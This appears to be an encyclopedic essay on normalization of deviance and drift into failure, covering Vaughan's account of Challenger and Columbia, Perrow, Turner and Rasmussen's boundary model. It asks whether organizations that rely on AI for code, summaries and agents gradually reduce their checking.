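# Drift into failure and normalization of deviance in organizations that depend on AI

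## Slow failure and reliance on AI: the background

Normalization of deviance and drift into failure are two accounts of how a competent organization can end up in disaster through small steps that each seem reasonable at the time. Both come from research on accidents in fields such as spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described normalization of deviance in 1996, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker published his theory of drift in 2011, building on work by the engineer Jens Rasmussen.

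Investigators trace some disasters to fraud or a broken part, but behind others they find years of ordinary work in which trained people followed the rules and nothing seemed wrong. The two accounts try to explain the second kind. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission named several rule violations by managers at NASA, the American space agency. Vaughan (1998) compared those actions with NASA's own documents and reports in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that the managers had followed the rules.

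*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a company that builds AI can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure. Judging whether this is right, and whether it also applies to the much larger number of organizations that only use AI, requires ideas that go back to the 1970s.

### Broken parts and changed practices

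A sociotechnical system is a set of people and machines that do a job together, along with the procedures and chain of command that connect them. Examples include a hospital and a reactor with its operators. The system's safety margin is the distance between how people operate it and the point at which they lose control of it. Nobody can measure that distance directly, which is a large part of the problem.

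Defence in depth is the standard way to protect the margin. Designers assume that any safeguard will sometimes fail, so they place several in a row. The psychologist James Reason pictured the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm follows only if the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are what Reason called active failures, the errors and violations of front-line workers. Others are latent failures. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* traces these to poor management decisions or flawed design. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which the holes open and close at random.

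The word "random" matters because the chance of a fault getting past every check depends on whether the checks miss faults independently. If three checks each miss one fault in ten, and the misses are independent, one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If each check then loosens until it misses one in five, a change the checkers might hardly notice, eight faults in a thousand get through, even though no part has broken. The true figure could well be higher, because a deadline that presses on one checker usually presses on the others too, so they tend to miss things on the same day.

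In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a reactor partly melted down. Barkett and colleagues draw attention to the years before the accident, when operators handled minor anomalies with improvised workarounds and seldom reported them, because nobody could treat every anomaly as a possible crisis and still run the plant. The workarounds became normal practice. By 1979, actual practice differed so much from the written procedures that the operators had neither the training nor the instructions to recognize what was happening. Unlike a stuck valve, which an engineer can find and replace, a practice that changes in this way has no moment of failure for an inspector to look for.

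### Incubation, normal accidents and everyday work

The British sociologist Barry Turner was the first to describe a slow phase common to disasters, which he called the incubation period in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He worked from public inquiry reports, and in a 1976 article he compared three of them, all on accidents that had been building for years. The retrospective *Barry Turner: The Under-Acknowledged Safety Pioneer* gives his sequence. People begin with shared beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions based on them. During incubation, events that contradict those beliefs pile up, and people either fail to notice them or misread them. An incident then exposes the gap between their beliefs and the actual hazards, and harm follows at once. Rescuers improvise, and eventually, often through an inquiry, people revise their beliefs.

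Turner gave several reasons why nobody acts during incubation. People hold fixed beliefs and habitually dismiss complaints from outsiders. A visible problem can distract them from a bigger one. Information may be too scattered or too noisy for anyone to piece together. Precautions may be so out of date that nobody notices a breach, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. Very little of this requires anyone to break a rule knowingly, so Turner thought the last error before a disaster was relatively unimportant. He stressed the organization itself, whose hierarchy can amplify a small mistake made near the centre and spread it in an orderly way everywhere else.

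His evidence comes from inquiries held after disasters, so it cannot show how many organizations had the same odd events and came to no harm. The American sociologist Charles Perrow later made the same criticism of accident investigations in general.

Perrow's own theory also began at Three Mile Island, but it has much less to do with time. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) sorts risky systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means a change in one place quickly forces changes elsewhere. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) lists its marks as processes that cannot wait, a rigid sequence of steps, a single main route to the goal and very little slack. Where a system has both properties, two or three trivial failures can combine and spread before anyone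 understands them. Perrow called such an accident "normal" because it follows from the system's design, not because it happens often. His theory also counts against defence in depth, since each extra alarm or backup adds complexity and may make a new kind of accident possible.

Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe", though people often apply it to any large technological disaster. He therefore excludes both Chernobyl and Fukushima. The owner of the Fukushima plant eventually admitted that it had known of the earthquake and tsunami danger and had chosen to ignore the warnings. Perrow argues that management failure caused the Fukushima disaster, and that complexity and coupling made it worse.

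Critics object mainly that the theory offers managers little advice beyond building simpler, more loosely coupled systems or giving some systems up, and that Perrow's categories are hard to apply. To illustrate the second problem, Roberto cites a dispute over commercial aviation, which many scholars class as prone to normal accidents although the designers of American air traffic control deliberately kept it loosely coupled. He also cites Scott Snook's study of the two American helicopters that American fighter jets shot down by mistake over northern Iraq in 1994. Snook could not say whether the organization was tightly or loosely coupled, and concluded that it moved between the two. This is the most useful criticism for the study of slow failure because it recognizes that coupling can change over time, and that a system can become tightly coupled without anyone deciding that it should.

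Resilience engineering, which took shape in the 2000s, starts from work that goes well. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) uses "Safety-I" for the familiar view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong, and adds "Safety-II", the view that it means as many things as possible going right. Hollnagel and his colleagues point out that when an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, hardly anyone studies the 9,999 successes. They attribute those successes to staff constantly adjusting what they do to fit the conditions, whatever the manual prescribes. They also note that under Safety-I, a perfectly safe organization has no accidents to count, so its safety staff struggle to prove that their work achieves anything and to justify their budget. Judging safety work this way could allow safety margins to shrink.

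Safety-II complicates any theory of drift. If staff keep a hospital running by adjusting how they work, a departure from written procedure is not by itself a sign of decay, and someone has to tell useful shortcuts from dangerous ones. Critics think the school has gone too far. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper, quotes a description of resilience engineering as "operating as close as possible to the boundaries of failure" and calls this the opposite of defence in depth. The criticism fits that description, but it fits Hollnagel and colleagues less well, since they propose keeping many existing methods and combining the two approaches.

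Vaughan's and Dekker's ideas are closer to Turner's than to Perrow's. *Barry Turner* reproduces a passage in which Dekker himself groups both normalization of deviance and drift into failure among the ideas that refer to disaster incubation "in one way or another".

### The amoral calculator

When managers go ahead despite warnings, most people assume that they gambled. Scholars of corporate crime call this the "amoral calculator" model, a term Vaughan takes from Robert Kagan and John Scholz. In this model, a manager breaks a rule when the gain, *B*, is greater than the penalty, *C*, multiplied by the probability of incurring it, *p* (*B* > *p* × *C*). Raising the penalty or catching more offenders should therefore reduce violations. Vaughan expected to find this kind of calculation at NASA. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization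 of Deviance’*, that from the commission's report it looked like "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

Some real cases support the model. Executives who fixed prices in the American heavy electrical equipment industry said they had known it was illegal. Documents from Ford show that the company weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto against a monetary value for the lives that would otherwise be lost. But when Vaughan reviewed the wider research in 1998, she found only weak support for the model. Peter Grabosky had examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found that costs and benefits had been carefully weighed in only two. Another study followed white-collar offenders for 126 months and found no sign that prison had deterred them from offending again. Surveys that gave managers invented scenarios did find some deterrent effect, but the researchers had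 told the managers that the act was a violation and had spelled out the likely costs and benefits, information that people rarely get at work.

In Vaughan's structural alternative, people choose sensibly, but their situation has already determined which options look sensible. Specialization adds to the effect because each employee may act legitimately while their combined actions amount to a violation that none of them can see. If this is what happened, higher penalties will do little good, because they only influence people who know they are taking a risk.

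Treating the structural account as the default would be a mistake, though. Seventeen cases is a small sample, and the fifteen without careful weighing were not necessarily cases of drift, since Vaughan also lists incompetence and misunderstanding of the law as causes. If Perrow has the facts right, the owner of Fukushima comes much closer to the calculator. Each case needs its own evidence about what people knew and when.

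### Three kinds of reliance on AI

An AI-dependent organization is one whose decisions, information or operations rely on AI outputs that it could not fully check or replace at short notice. This reliance takes three forms, and many organizations will have more than one.

In the simplest form of reliance on AI, AI produces work and people approve it, and software is the clearest example. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, which human developers then review. The share was 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent by the autumn of 2025. The figure covers Google alone, and the share across the industry has not been measured, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software firm Sonar, respondents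 estimated that AI produced an average of 42 per cent of their own code in 2025. None of these figures measures how closely people read the code before approving it.

Approval is spreading well beyond software. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders, and nearly two-thirds said that their organizations use AI across several functions or have built it deeply into daily operations. Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*, also reports that leaders now have to review more AI-generated work, while 37 per cent call the ownership of AI-related leadership decisions inconsistent or unclear. Unclear ownership is directly relevant to Turner's argument, because a warning is easy to miss when nobody is responsible for it.

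AI can also condense what managers read, in which case the manager may never see the original and has nothing to approve or reject. Birchall (2026), in *Hachette’s CEO says AI shortcuts are creating a ‘worse C-suite’*, describes executives who save hours by having AI summarize articles and write their emails, and one publishing chief who objects and writes every email himself. Good figures are scarce. Chandler (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, reports a Board Intelligence finding that 98 per cent of mid-market company boards are discussing or implementing AI to assist high-level decisions. This includes boards that have only discussed it, so the figure indicates interest and gives only an upper limit on use.

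Finally, AI agents can act on their own while people supervise them from a distance or check the results afterwards. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that the company's engineers had moved from prompting AI to supervising autonomous digital teams, and that agents and developers together had finished a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls such claims about time "pretty impossible to fact-check". Even if the figure is accurate, it measures speed and doesn't show how much the agents do unattended.

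In about eighteen months, the share of Google's new code generated by AI rose from a quarter to three quarters, and the company moved from checking AI's suggestions towards supervising AI agents. Each step extended the one before, which resembles the early part of Turner's sequence. It also resembles a company testing a useful tool and sensibly using it more. The published figures are not enough to tell the two apart, because they measure how much AI does and not how much safety margin remains.

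One question is whether reliance on AI leads organizations along the incremental path that Vaughan and Dekker describe, in which people at each stage accept a little less checking than they once thought necessary. If it does, a second question is whether the same pattern can explain gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of function to AI, without a sudden takeover. The second question is harder to test. In the cases that Turner and Vaughan studied, an accident ended the slow phase and gave investigators a date to work back from, but a society that handed over its functions one at a time might never have such a date.

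## Normalization of deviance: Vaughan's account of Challenger and Columbia

Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for how an organization comes to accept repeated departures from its own expected standard. She developed it from one case, the decisions NASA and a contractor made about a pair of rubber seals between 1977 and January 1986. She later applied it to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

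### The O-rings, 1977 to 1986

Each shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the burning gas inside. The primary ring sealed the joint, and the secondary ring was a backup. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch either ring.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, traced the problem with the booster joint back to a test in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight. Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches (a little over a millimetre), which loosened the fit of the O-rings just when they had to seal. Thiokol did not think this would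 cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, disagreed. In October 1977 he reported that "no change" to the design was "unacceptable" and recommended a new joint. He also wrote two memos that his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

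In 1980 NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", with the R for "redundant" because the part had a backup. But NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once pressure in the motor passed 40 per cent of its maximum. The shuttle first flew in April 1981, and on its second flight, that November, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Nobody reported this to the top-level review before the next mission, and Marshall did not give it a tracking number as it did for other anomalies. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring was not a reliable backup and changed the joint to Criticality 1. The failure of a Criticality 1 part can destroy the shuttle, and according to the Presidential Commission, NASA's rules required a waiver before anyone could use such a part.

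NASA kept flying the shuttle. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that primary rings eroded on 14 of the 24 missions before the Challenger accident, including nine of the last ten. One of the worst cases came in January 1985, after a shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three nights at about 20°F (−7°C). According to the Presidential Commission, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in July 1985, after a secondary ring had also eroded. The manager of the booster project waived it before every remaining flight. Challenger took off on 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later.

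### How the misconduct hypothesis collapsed

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she gave up her expectation of misconduct at NASA. She defined misconduct as requiring broken rules, so she checked the three most controversial violations that the commission had alleged against NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that all three actions had followed the rules. She dropped the hypothesis and began reconstructing every decision on the boosters from 1977 to 1985. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents on the case and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

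Much of the misunderstanding was about words. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review of a problem but did not forbid a launch. Based on that review, managers could make an exception to a rule, which they recorded in a signed document called a waiver. Commission members thought that to "waive" a launch constraint meant to ignore it, and they were angry that a manager could do so.

The phrase "acceptable risk" caused similar trouble. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission who likened the launches to Russian roulette, was astonished to find it on the engineering charts for the boosters, the only charts the commission had examined. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and found the reason in a 1981 NASA document. Since nobody could remove every risk from an experimental vehicle, engineers had to decide before each launch whether the remaining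 risks were acceptable. Even "catastrophe", which the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly used in a 1985 memo, was an official category of failure that NASA had assigned to more than 700 parts.

In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) gives two more reasons to doubt that managers gambled to keep to the schedule. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves recommended the earlier flights with damaged rings. And managers who thought the morning too cold could have used that day's afternoon launch window, when the forecast was between 40 and 50°F. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Thiokol's engineers wanted at least 53°F, which the afternoon forecast didn't reach either.

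Vaughan's criticism of the Presidential Commission is also slightly overstated in places. She says its report turned Ray's objection to "no change" into a verdict that the design itself was unacceptable. The chapter on the joint's history does open with a loose summary of that kind, but the commission quotes Ray correctly a few pages later. It also quotes the 1979 memo he wrote for his chief, which called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Her statement that managers followed every launch rule is also hard to reconcile with the missing report and tracking number in 1982, although an omission is not necessarily a violation.

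Her main finding doesn't depend on these details. NASA had rules for making exceptions, and its staff used them, so each departure from the design came with an analysis and a signature. An auditor who checked only for compliance would have found little wrong.

### The five-step sequence

The engineers and managers responsible for the boosters formed what Vaughan calls a work group. When she put their decisions in order, she found the same five steps repeating:

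1. An inspection after a flight reveals a signal of potential danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. The group officially acknowledges that the risk has increased.
3. Engineers review the evidence, using tests and calculations.
4. The group officially accepts the risk, and the anomaly now counts as normal.
5. The shuttle flies again.

If the flight went well, the decision in step 4 became a precedent. After the first damage, engineers calculated a safety margin and concluded that a ring could lose more rubber and still seal. At the next review they compared new damage with that margin. The original design allowed no erosion, but no one applied that standard anymore. One manager told Vaughan that once you have accepted a first anomaly, "You can't go back."

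According to the Presidential Commission, the second flight in 1981 produced the deepest burn ever found on a primary ring in a field joint, the type of joint that failed on Challenger. Later damage was more frequent, and it reached a secondary ring in a different joint. Vaughan writes that the group accepted "more and more erosion", but in the depth of field-joint damage, the biggest concession came first, and later damage fell within what the group had already accepted. If other cases are similar, the first acceptance deserves the most scrutiny, since people still remember the original standard at that point.

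### Production of culture and culture of production

Vaughan explains the sequence with two concepts. The production of culture is the process by which the work group created a shared belief that the boosters were an acceptable risk. The culture of production is the set of beliefs in the engineering profession and at NASA that made it seem normal to keep launching.

The group's belief grew out of the information it received. The shuttle was a new, reusable design, so everyone expected it to come back with some damage. Vaughan sorts the warnings about the O-rings into three types. Mixed signals were damage followed by a repair and then several clean flights, which suggested that the repair had worked. Weak signals seemed unlikely to recur. The cold launch of January 1985 was a weak signal because nobody expected Florida to have such a run of freezing nights again. Routine signals came so often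 that they stopped being alarming. By 1985 the group was using a new procedure to seat the rings properly. The procedure made erosion more likely, so when erosion appeared on flight after flight, engineers took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

Vaughan writes that most launches had no booster anomalies, but the count that Sedlar and colleagues give implies that this was true only of the early years, when five of the first 14 flights had eroded primary rings. It was plainly untrue of the last ten. The engineers tolerated erosion of the primary ring because they trusted the secondary ring as a backup, even though NASA had officially stopped counting on it in December 1982. Test results left open the possibility that the secondary ring would seal before the pressure got too high, but the engineers' working belief was still more optimistic than NASA's own classification.

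The culture of production made three demands on the group. NASA's technical culture, which dated from the Apollo Moon programme, required rigorous numerical evidence. Political accountability meant watching cost and schedule, because NASA had won support in Congress by promising a shuttle that would largely pay for itself. Bureaucratic accountability meant following procedures, which increased in number every year.

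These demands worked together. As long as the numbers showed that the boosters were safe, an engineer's hunch was not enough to interrupt the schedule to run the long tests that might have explained the erosion. People also felt that they had done all they could because they had followed every procedure. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. A booster sank if its parachute failed, which was expensive, whereas on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings".

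The two concepts explain why the work group carried on. Vaughan's explanation for why nobody stopped the group is structural secrecy, meaning that hierarchy and condensed reporting hid the seriousness of the problem from everyone else.

Vaughan thinks the same causes produced the final decision. On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference about the cold forecast. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Their charts, prepared in a hurry, also contained evidence of damage at 75°F, which seemed to undercut the argument about cold. Managers at Marshall challenged them harshly. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation.

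NASA was asking for the same standard of proof to stop a launch as it normally required to approve one. The engineers said afterwards that they had lacked the data to convince NASA, but they did have it. Nobody in the work group had thought to chart temperature against booster damage for all the launches. After the accident, two investigators without engineering training did so and found a clear connection.

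### Columbia and the foam

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had made a hole in the left wing. In a chapter for a history volume published by NASA, Vaughan compares the foam with Challenger's O-rings. The design specifications allowed neither foam strikes nor O-ring erosion, and in both cases engineers accepted the first occurrence and then later ones.

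The foam became normal even earlier than the erosion. Thousands of tiles protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry, and its designers expected every flight to damage some of them, so they planned and budgeted for replacing tiles as ordinary maintenance. When the first flight returned in 1981 with tiles damaged by foam, engineers treated this as a maintenance problem too. Sedlar and colleagues report that foam came off on at least 30 missions before the accident. Only months before Columbia's last flight, NASA downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item".

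Before Challenger, worried engineers had written memos about the O-rings. Vaughan found no similar series of memos about the foam, and suggests this may be because it was classified early on as a maintenance problem. One of her five steps, the official acknowledgement of increased risk, hardly took place. Listening for dissent is less likely to reveal the process in a case like this, because a problem that people treat as routine from the start may never worry anyone enough to write a memo.

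Chapter 8 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report covers the accident's organizational causes. As Vaughan summarizes the chapter in *System Effects*, the board concluded that the accident resulted from a failure of NASA's whole organizational system and that the causes of Challenger were still in place. The board found three connected layers of causes: engineers and managers had normalized one anomaly after another, political and budget decisions outside NASA had created a culture of production inside it, and structural secrecy had kept senior officials and safety staff from seeing how serious the problem was.

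After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers who had made the decisions and set up a new central safety office, among many other changes. But that office never received the direct authority over safety staff that the presidential commission had called for, and the programmes still funded the local safety offices that were meant to check them. Later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid other improvements. Vaughan had argued in 1996 that replacing managers would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same pressures.

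She regards Columbia as confirmation of her account, and it is fair to say that she had predicted a second accident, although she gave no date. But she worked on the board's staff and wrote most of chapter 8, so the chapter's agreement with her book is not independent support. NASA's classifications of the foam are better evidence because NASA made them before the accident, and so before she joined the investigation.

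### Whose norm?

Normalization of deviance differs from knowing rule-breaking because the people at NASA believed they were following the rules. It also differs from negligence, since they inspected the boosters after every flight and analysed what they found. Its difference from a justified change of standard is much less obvious. A prediction of zero erosion could have been too strict, and engineers who learn that a part tolerates more wear than they expected are right to revise their limits. The strongest evidence against NASA's revision is that, as Vaughan puts it, the engineers understood that the boosters were working but not why.

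Normalization of deviance can also be hard to distinguish from deliberate rule-breaking, because someone can know that an act is illegal and still regard it as ordinary business. The electrical equipment executives who knowingly fixed prices were following the norms of their industry, so Vaughan suspects that normalization played a part there too.

Writers differ on which norm the "deviance" departs from. In the O-ring case, it was NASA and Thiokol's own prediction, made before the shuttle flew. Later definitions use other norms. Sedlar and colleagues describe people who repeatedly depart from standard operating procedures without suffering harm. Challenger fits that definition poorly, because Vaughan's main finding was that NASA had followed its procedures. *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu, 2024) refers to departures from "correct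 or proper" decisions, behaviours or conditions. Somebody then has to decide what was proper, and an investigator who already knows about the accident will easily find faults.

Vaughan's original version is the easiest to test because it compares an organization's later practice with what the organization expected beforehand, but this requires a record of those expectations. NASA had design specifications, but an organization that starts using AI without writing down how much checking it considers necessary will have no such record.

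### Power, puppets and dissent

Perrow, who proposed the theory of normal accidents, criticizes Vaughan for attributing to culture what he attributes to power. On this view, the Challenger decision can be explained without a theory of shared belief, because managers had the authority to overrule engineers and used it.

Vaughan comes closest to replying in her 1998 article, where she holds powerful people responsible for creating the conditions for the disaster years in advance. Politicians and senior NASA officials made cheap, routine flights a priority, handed more work to contractors and let civilians fly in order to promote the agency. In her account, their power had already shaped what engineers thought was normal before anyone had to overrule them. She adds that these leaders did not intend any harm, which answers the charge of misconduct but not Perrow's, since people can use power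 without meaning harm.

Vaughan and Perrow both seem to be right, but about different periods. Between 1977 and 1985, managers usually had nothing to overrule because the engineers themselves recommended flying, and Vaughan's account explains this better than Perrow's. On the night before the launch, power mattered more. By Vaughan's own account, an administrator who knew little about the technology took charge of Thiokol's private discussion, and the engineers had no new data when the managers changed the recommendation. Meanwhile, the most senior decision-maker from Marshall was already listing the people he would have to call to stop the launch. If Thiokol's four managers had lacked the authority to reverse their engineers, the launch would probably not have gone ahead that morning.

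Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch most vigorously, objected for another reason. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." She reports that he was the only one to object to her interpretation, and that he felt her explanation had taken away his capacity to act. He had a point, since he worked in the same culture as everyone else and still argued against the launch. Vaughan can explain why NASA gave his argument so little weight, but has more trouble explaining why he made it when others did not. Her later *System Effects* allows more for dissent like his, because it adopts the principle that structure strongly influences what people do without fully determining it.

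Allan McDonald's actions are harder to reconcile with Vaughan's account. He was Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site in Florida that night. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* records that he continued to support the recommendation not to launch, because of the O-rings and for two other reasons, and that he told the commission about the teleconference, which NASA had not mentioned. Vaughan stresses that people at the other sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers in Utah still objected. That may be true of the engineers in Utah, but McDonald also opposed the launch, and he was in Florida. NASA's silence afterwards also looks more like deliberate concealment than anything Vaughan found in the earlier record, though it does not show that managers had knowingly gambled before the accident.

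*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports that engineers also told the commission they had been discussing the joints for years, especially how they behaved in cold weather. This conflicts with Vaughan's claim that cold was only a weak signal until the evening before the launch. Vaughan answers that fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly himself said that after the cold launch of January 1985 there had been "no scramble to get temperature data".

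### What 33 studies found in other industries

Other researchers have applied the concept to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and chemical plants. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for work on normalization of deviance or of risk, and found 147 papers. They kept 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries, leaving out those that discussed only the space shuttle. Fourteen of the 33 were about healthcare.

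Seven themes recurred across the main industries:

- people getting used to risk
- production pressure
- the design of procedures and workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of bad consequences
- the response to early warnings

The reviewers arranged these themes in a cycle. People take a shortcut under pressure, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the starting point for the next one. In one Australian rail study, drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster, which made trains more likely to pass a stop signal. Another study found that experienced pilots had become used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than less experienced ones. Several papers suggested that a new safeguard can make things worse, because staff feel protected and start skipping older precautions.

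The most useful evidence in the review comes from outside the 33 papers. Robin Dillon and colleagues had charted the number of anomalies reported on shuttle missions before each of the two accidents, and it fell both times. They thought it more likely that staff had stopped reporting familiar problems than that engineers had fixed them. The fall alone can't show which explanation is right, since successful repairs would also reduce the number of reports.

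The review shows that people in many fields recognize the pattern, but it can't show how common it is or how often it leads to harm. Thirteen of the 33 papers are purely conceptual, most of the others analyse cases or incident reports, and the reviewers did not grade their quality. The reviewers also searched for papers that already used the concept, so they were unlikely to find organizations where standards slipped and then recovered, or where a relaxed standard turned out to be safe. They excluded finance, retail and project management because they thought people probably have different reasons for cutting corners when nobody's physical safety is at stake. Many organizations that rely on AI do that kind of office work, so the evidence from hospitals and oil rigs may not carry over to them.

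## Drift into failure: Rasmussen's boundaries and Dekker's theory

Vaughan's five steps begin when somebody sees an anomaly, such as an eroded ring, but drift into failure can happen without anyone seeing one. In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker uses "drift into failure" to mean the slow, stepwise movement of a whole organization towards the edge of safe operation, through decisions that each made sense locally. He built the idea on Rasmussen's model from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997).

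### Three boundaries and two gradients

Rasmussen began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. Accident records led him to study plant operators, then managers, and finally the law. He came to see safety as a problem of control. In his view, an accident happens when people lose control of a physical process that can hurt someone, and everyone from legislators to machine operators has some part in keeping that control.

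Rasmussen thought written rules were a poor guide to how people actually work. Nobody follows instructions to the letter, except when civil servants "work to rule" as a form of strike. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did.

Rasmussen asks what limits people's choices and what pushes them. People can do the same job in many ways, and he draws this freedom as a space with three boundaries. An organization that crosses the first goes out of business. If it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can bear. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and an organization that crosses it may lose control.

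Two pressures, which he calls gradients, act inside this space. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure. Staff look for the easiest way to do the job, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Both move the work towards the boundary of acceptable performance. A safety campaign can push back, but only while someone keeps it up.

People also vary how they work from day to day because conditions change. Rasmussen compares these variations to the "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas. He expects the gradients to turn what would otherwise be movement in every direction into a systematic migration towards the boundary.

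Even slight pressure can move an organization towards the boundary. Suppose a department makes 100 small changes to its working methods, and each moves it one step towards the boundary or one step away. If both directions are equally likely, the department will on average end up where it began, and usually within about ten steps of that point. If 60 changes go towards the boundary because those are the ones that save time, it ends up 20 steps closer. Someone reviewing the changes one by one would still find 40 that moved the department away from the boundary.

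Adding safety margin may not help for long, because people tend to adapt in ways that use it up. Rasmussen gives radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. He also worried that technology was changing much faster than management, and that legislation was slower still.

### Why layers of defence decay

Rasmussen argues that defence in depth makes this migration harder to see, even though it should protect an organization from it. When there are several safeguards, a breach of one has no immediate visible effect. Someone who skips a check saves time and sees nothing go wrong. Whether skipping it was safe depends on whether people elsewhere have kept up the other checks, which that person usually cannot know. Rasmussen concludes that under strong cost pressure the defences are "likely to degenerate systematically through time".

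His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries came aboard overloaded, and the ship carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. The company had also moved the ship from its usual route to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different and the crew had to change their docking procedure. Managers were pressing the crew for time. The people behind these decisions worked in different departments and companies. Each was trying to keep costs down, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up.

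Rasmussen adds that if the crew had avoided the final error, some other event would very likely have caused the accident later. He cannot test this. It is plausible for a ship that had become unstable in several ways, but a company that avoids an accident also gets another chance to notice the problem.

### Going solid

Cook and Rasmussen (2005) point out in *Going solid* that only an accident gives unambiguous information about where the boundary of acceptable performance lies. Organizations therefore set their own line, which Cook and Rasmussen call the marginal boundary, some way short of where they think the danger begins. The paper uses "operating point" for the way an organization is working at a given moment.

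Organizations under pressure to save money and effort are tempted to cross the marginal boundary on purpose. Cook and Rasmussen call this crossing "flirting with the margin". When no accident follows, people may move the boundary outwards a little. They usually move it back in immediately after a painful and well-publicized accident, then gradually move it out again during long quiet periods.

They also describe a danger that depends less on where the operating point is than on how far it can jump. "Going solid" is nuclear power slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water. Without steam to absorb changes in pressure, the boiler suddenly becomes hard to control. Something similar can happen in hospitals. In one large American hospital, a surgical team finishing an operation found the recovery room full. One of the patients there was waiting for a bed in intensive care. The patient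 in that bed was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The relative was late, and this held up the operating theatre.

The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Cook and Rasmussen report that in such conditions staff may claim that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to save the bed for someone else. These tricks make sense for each unit and keep the hospital full. The hospital may do better financially because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so the loss of slack can look like good management.

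Cook and Rasmussen warn that information technology is "a potent form of coupling", and that creeping margins may cancel out the safety it adds. Their reasoning would also apply to an organization that depends on AI and no longer has the staff to do the work by hand. An outage that once caused an hour's delay could then stop every department that relied on the AI's output.

### What the simulations add

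In 2021, Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's model into a computer simulation built from feedback loops. According to *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022), they merged the cost and workload boundaries into one, so the operating point moves up and down a single line. Efficiency pressure pushes it down towards the safety boundary, and safety pressure pushes it back up.

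Both the marginal boundary and the efficiency boundary can move. When the operating point dips below the marginal boundary without an accident, that boundary moves down, which weakens the safety pressure, and the next dip goes deeper. The efficiency boundary also moves, because once the organization has run at a lower cost for a while without harm, that cost becomes the new target. Both processes are self-reinforcing, which is not obvious from Rasmussen's drawing of fixed boundaries.

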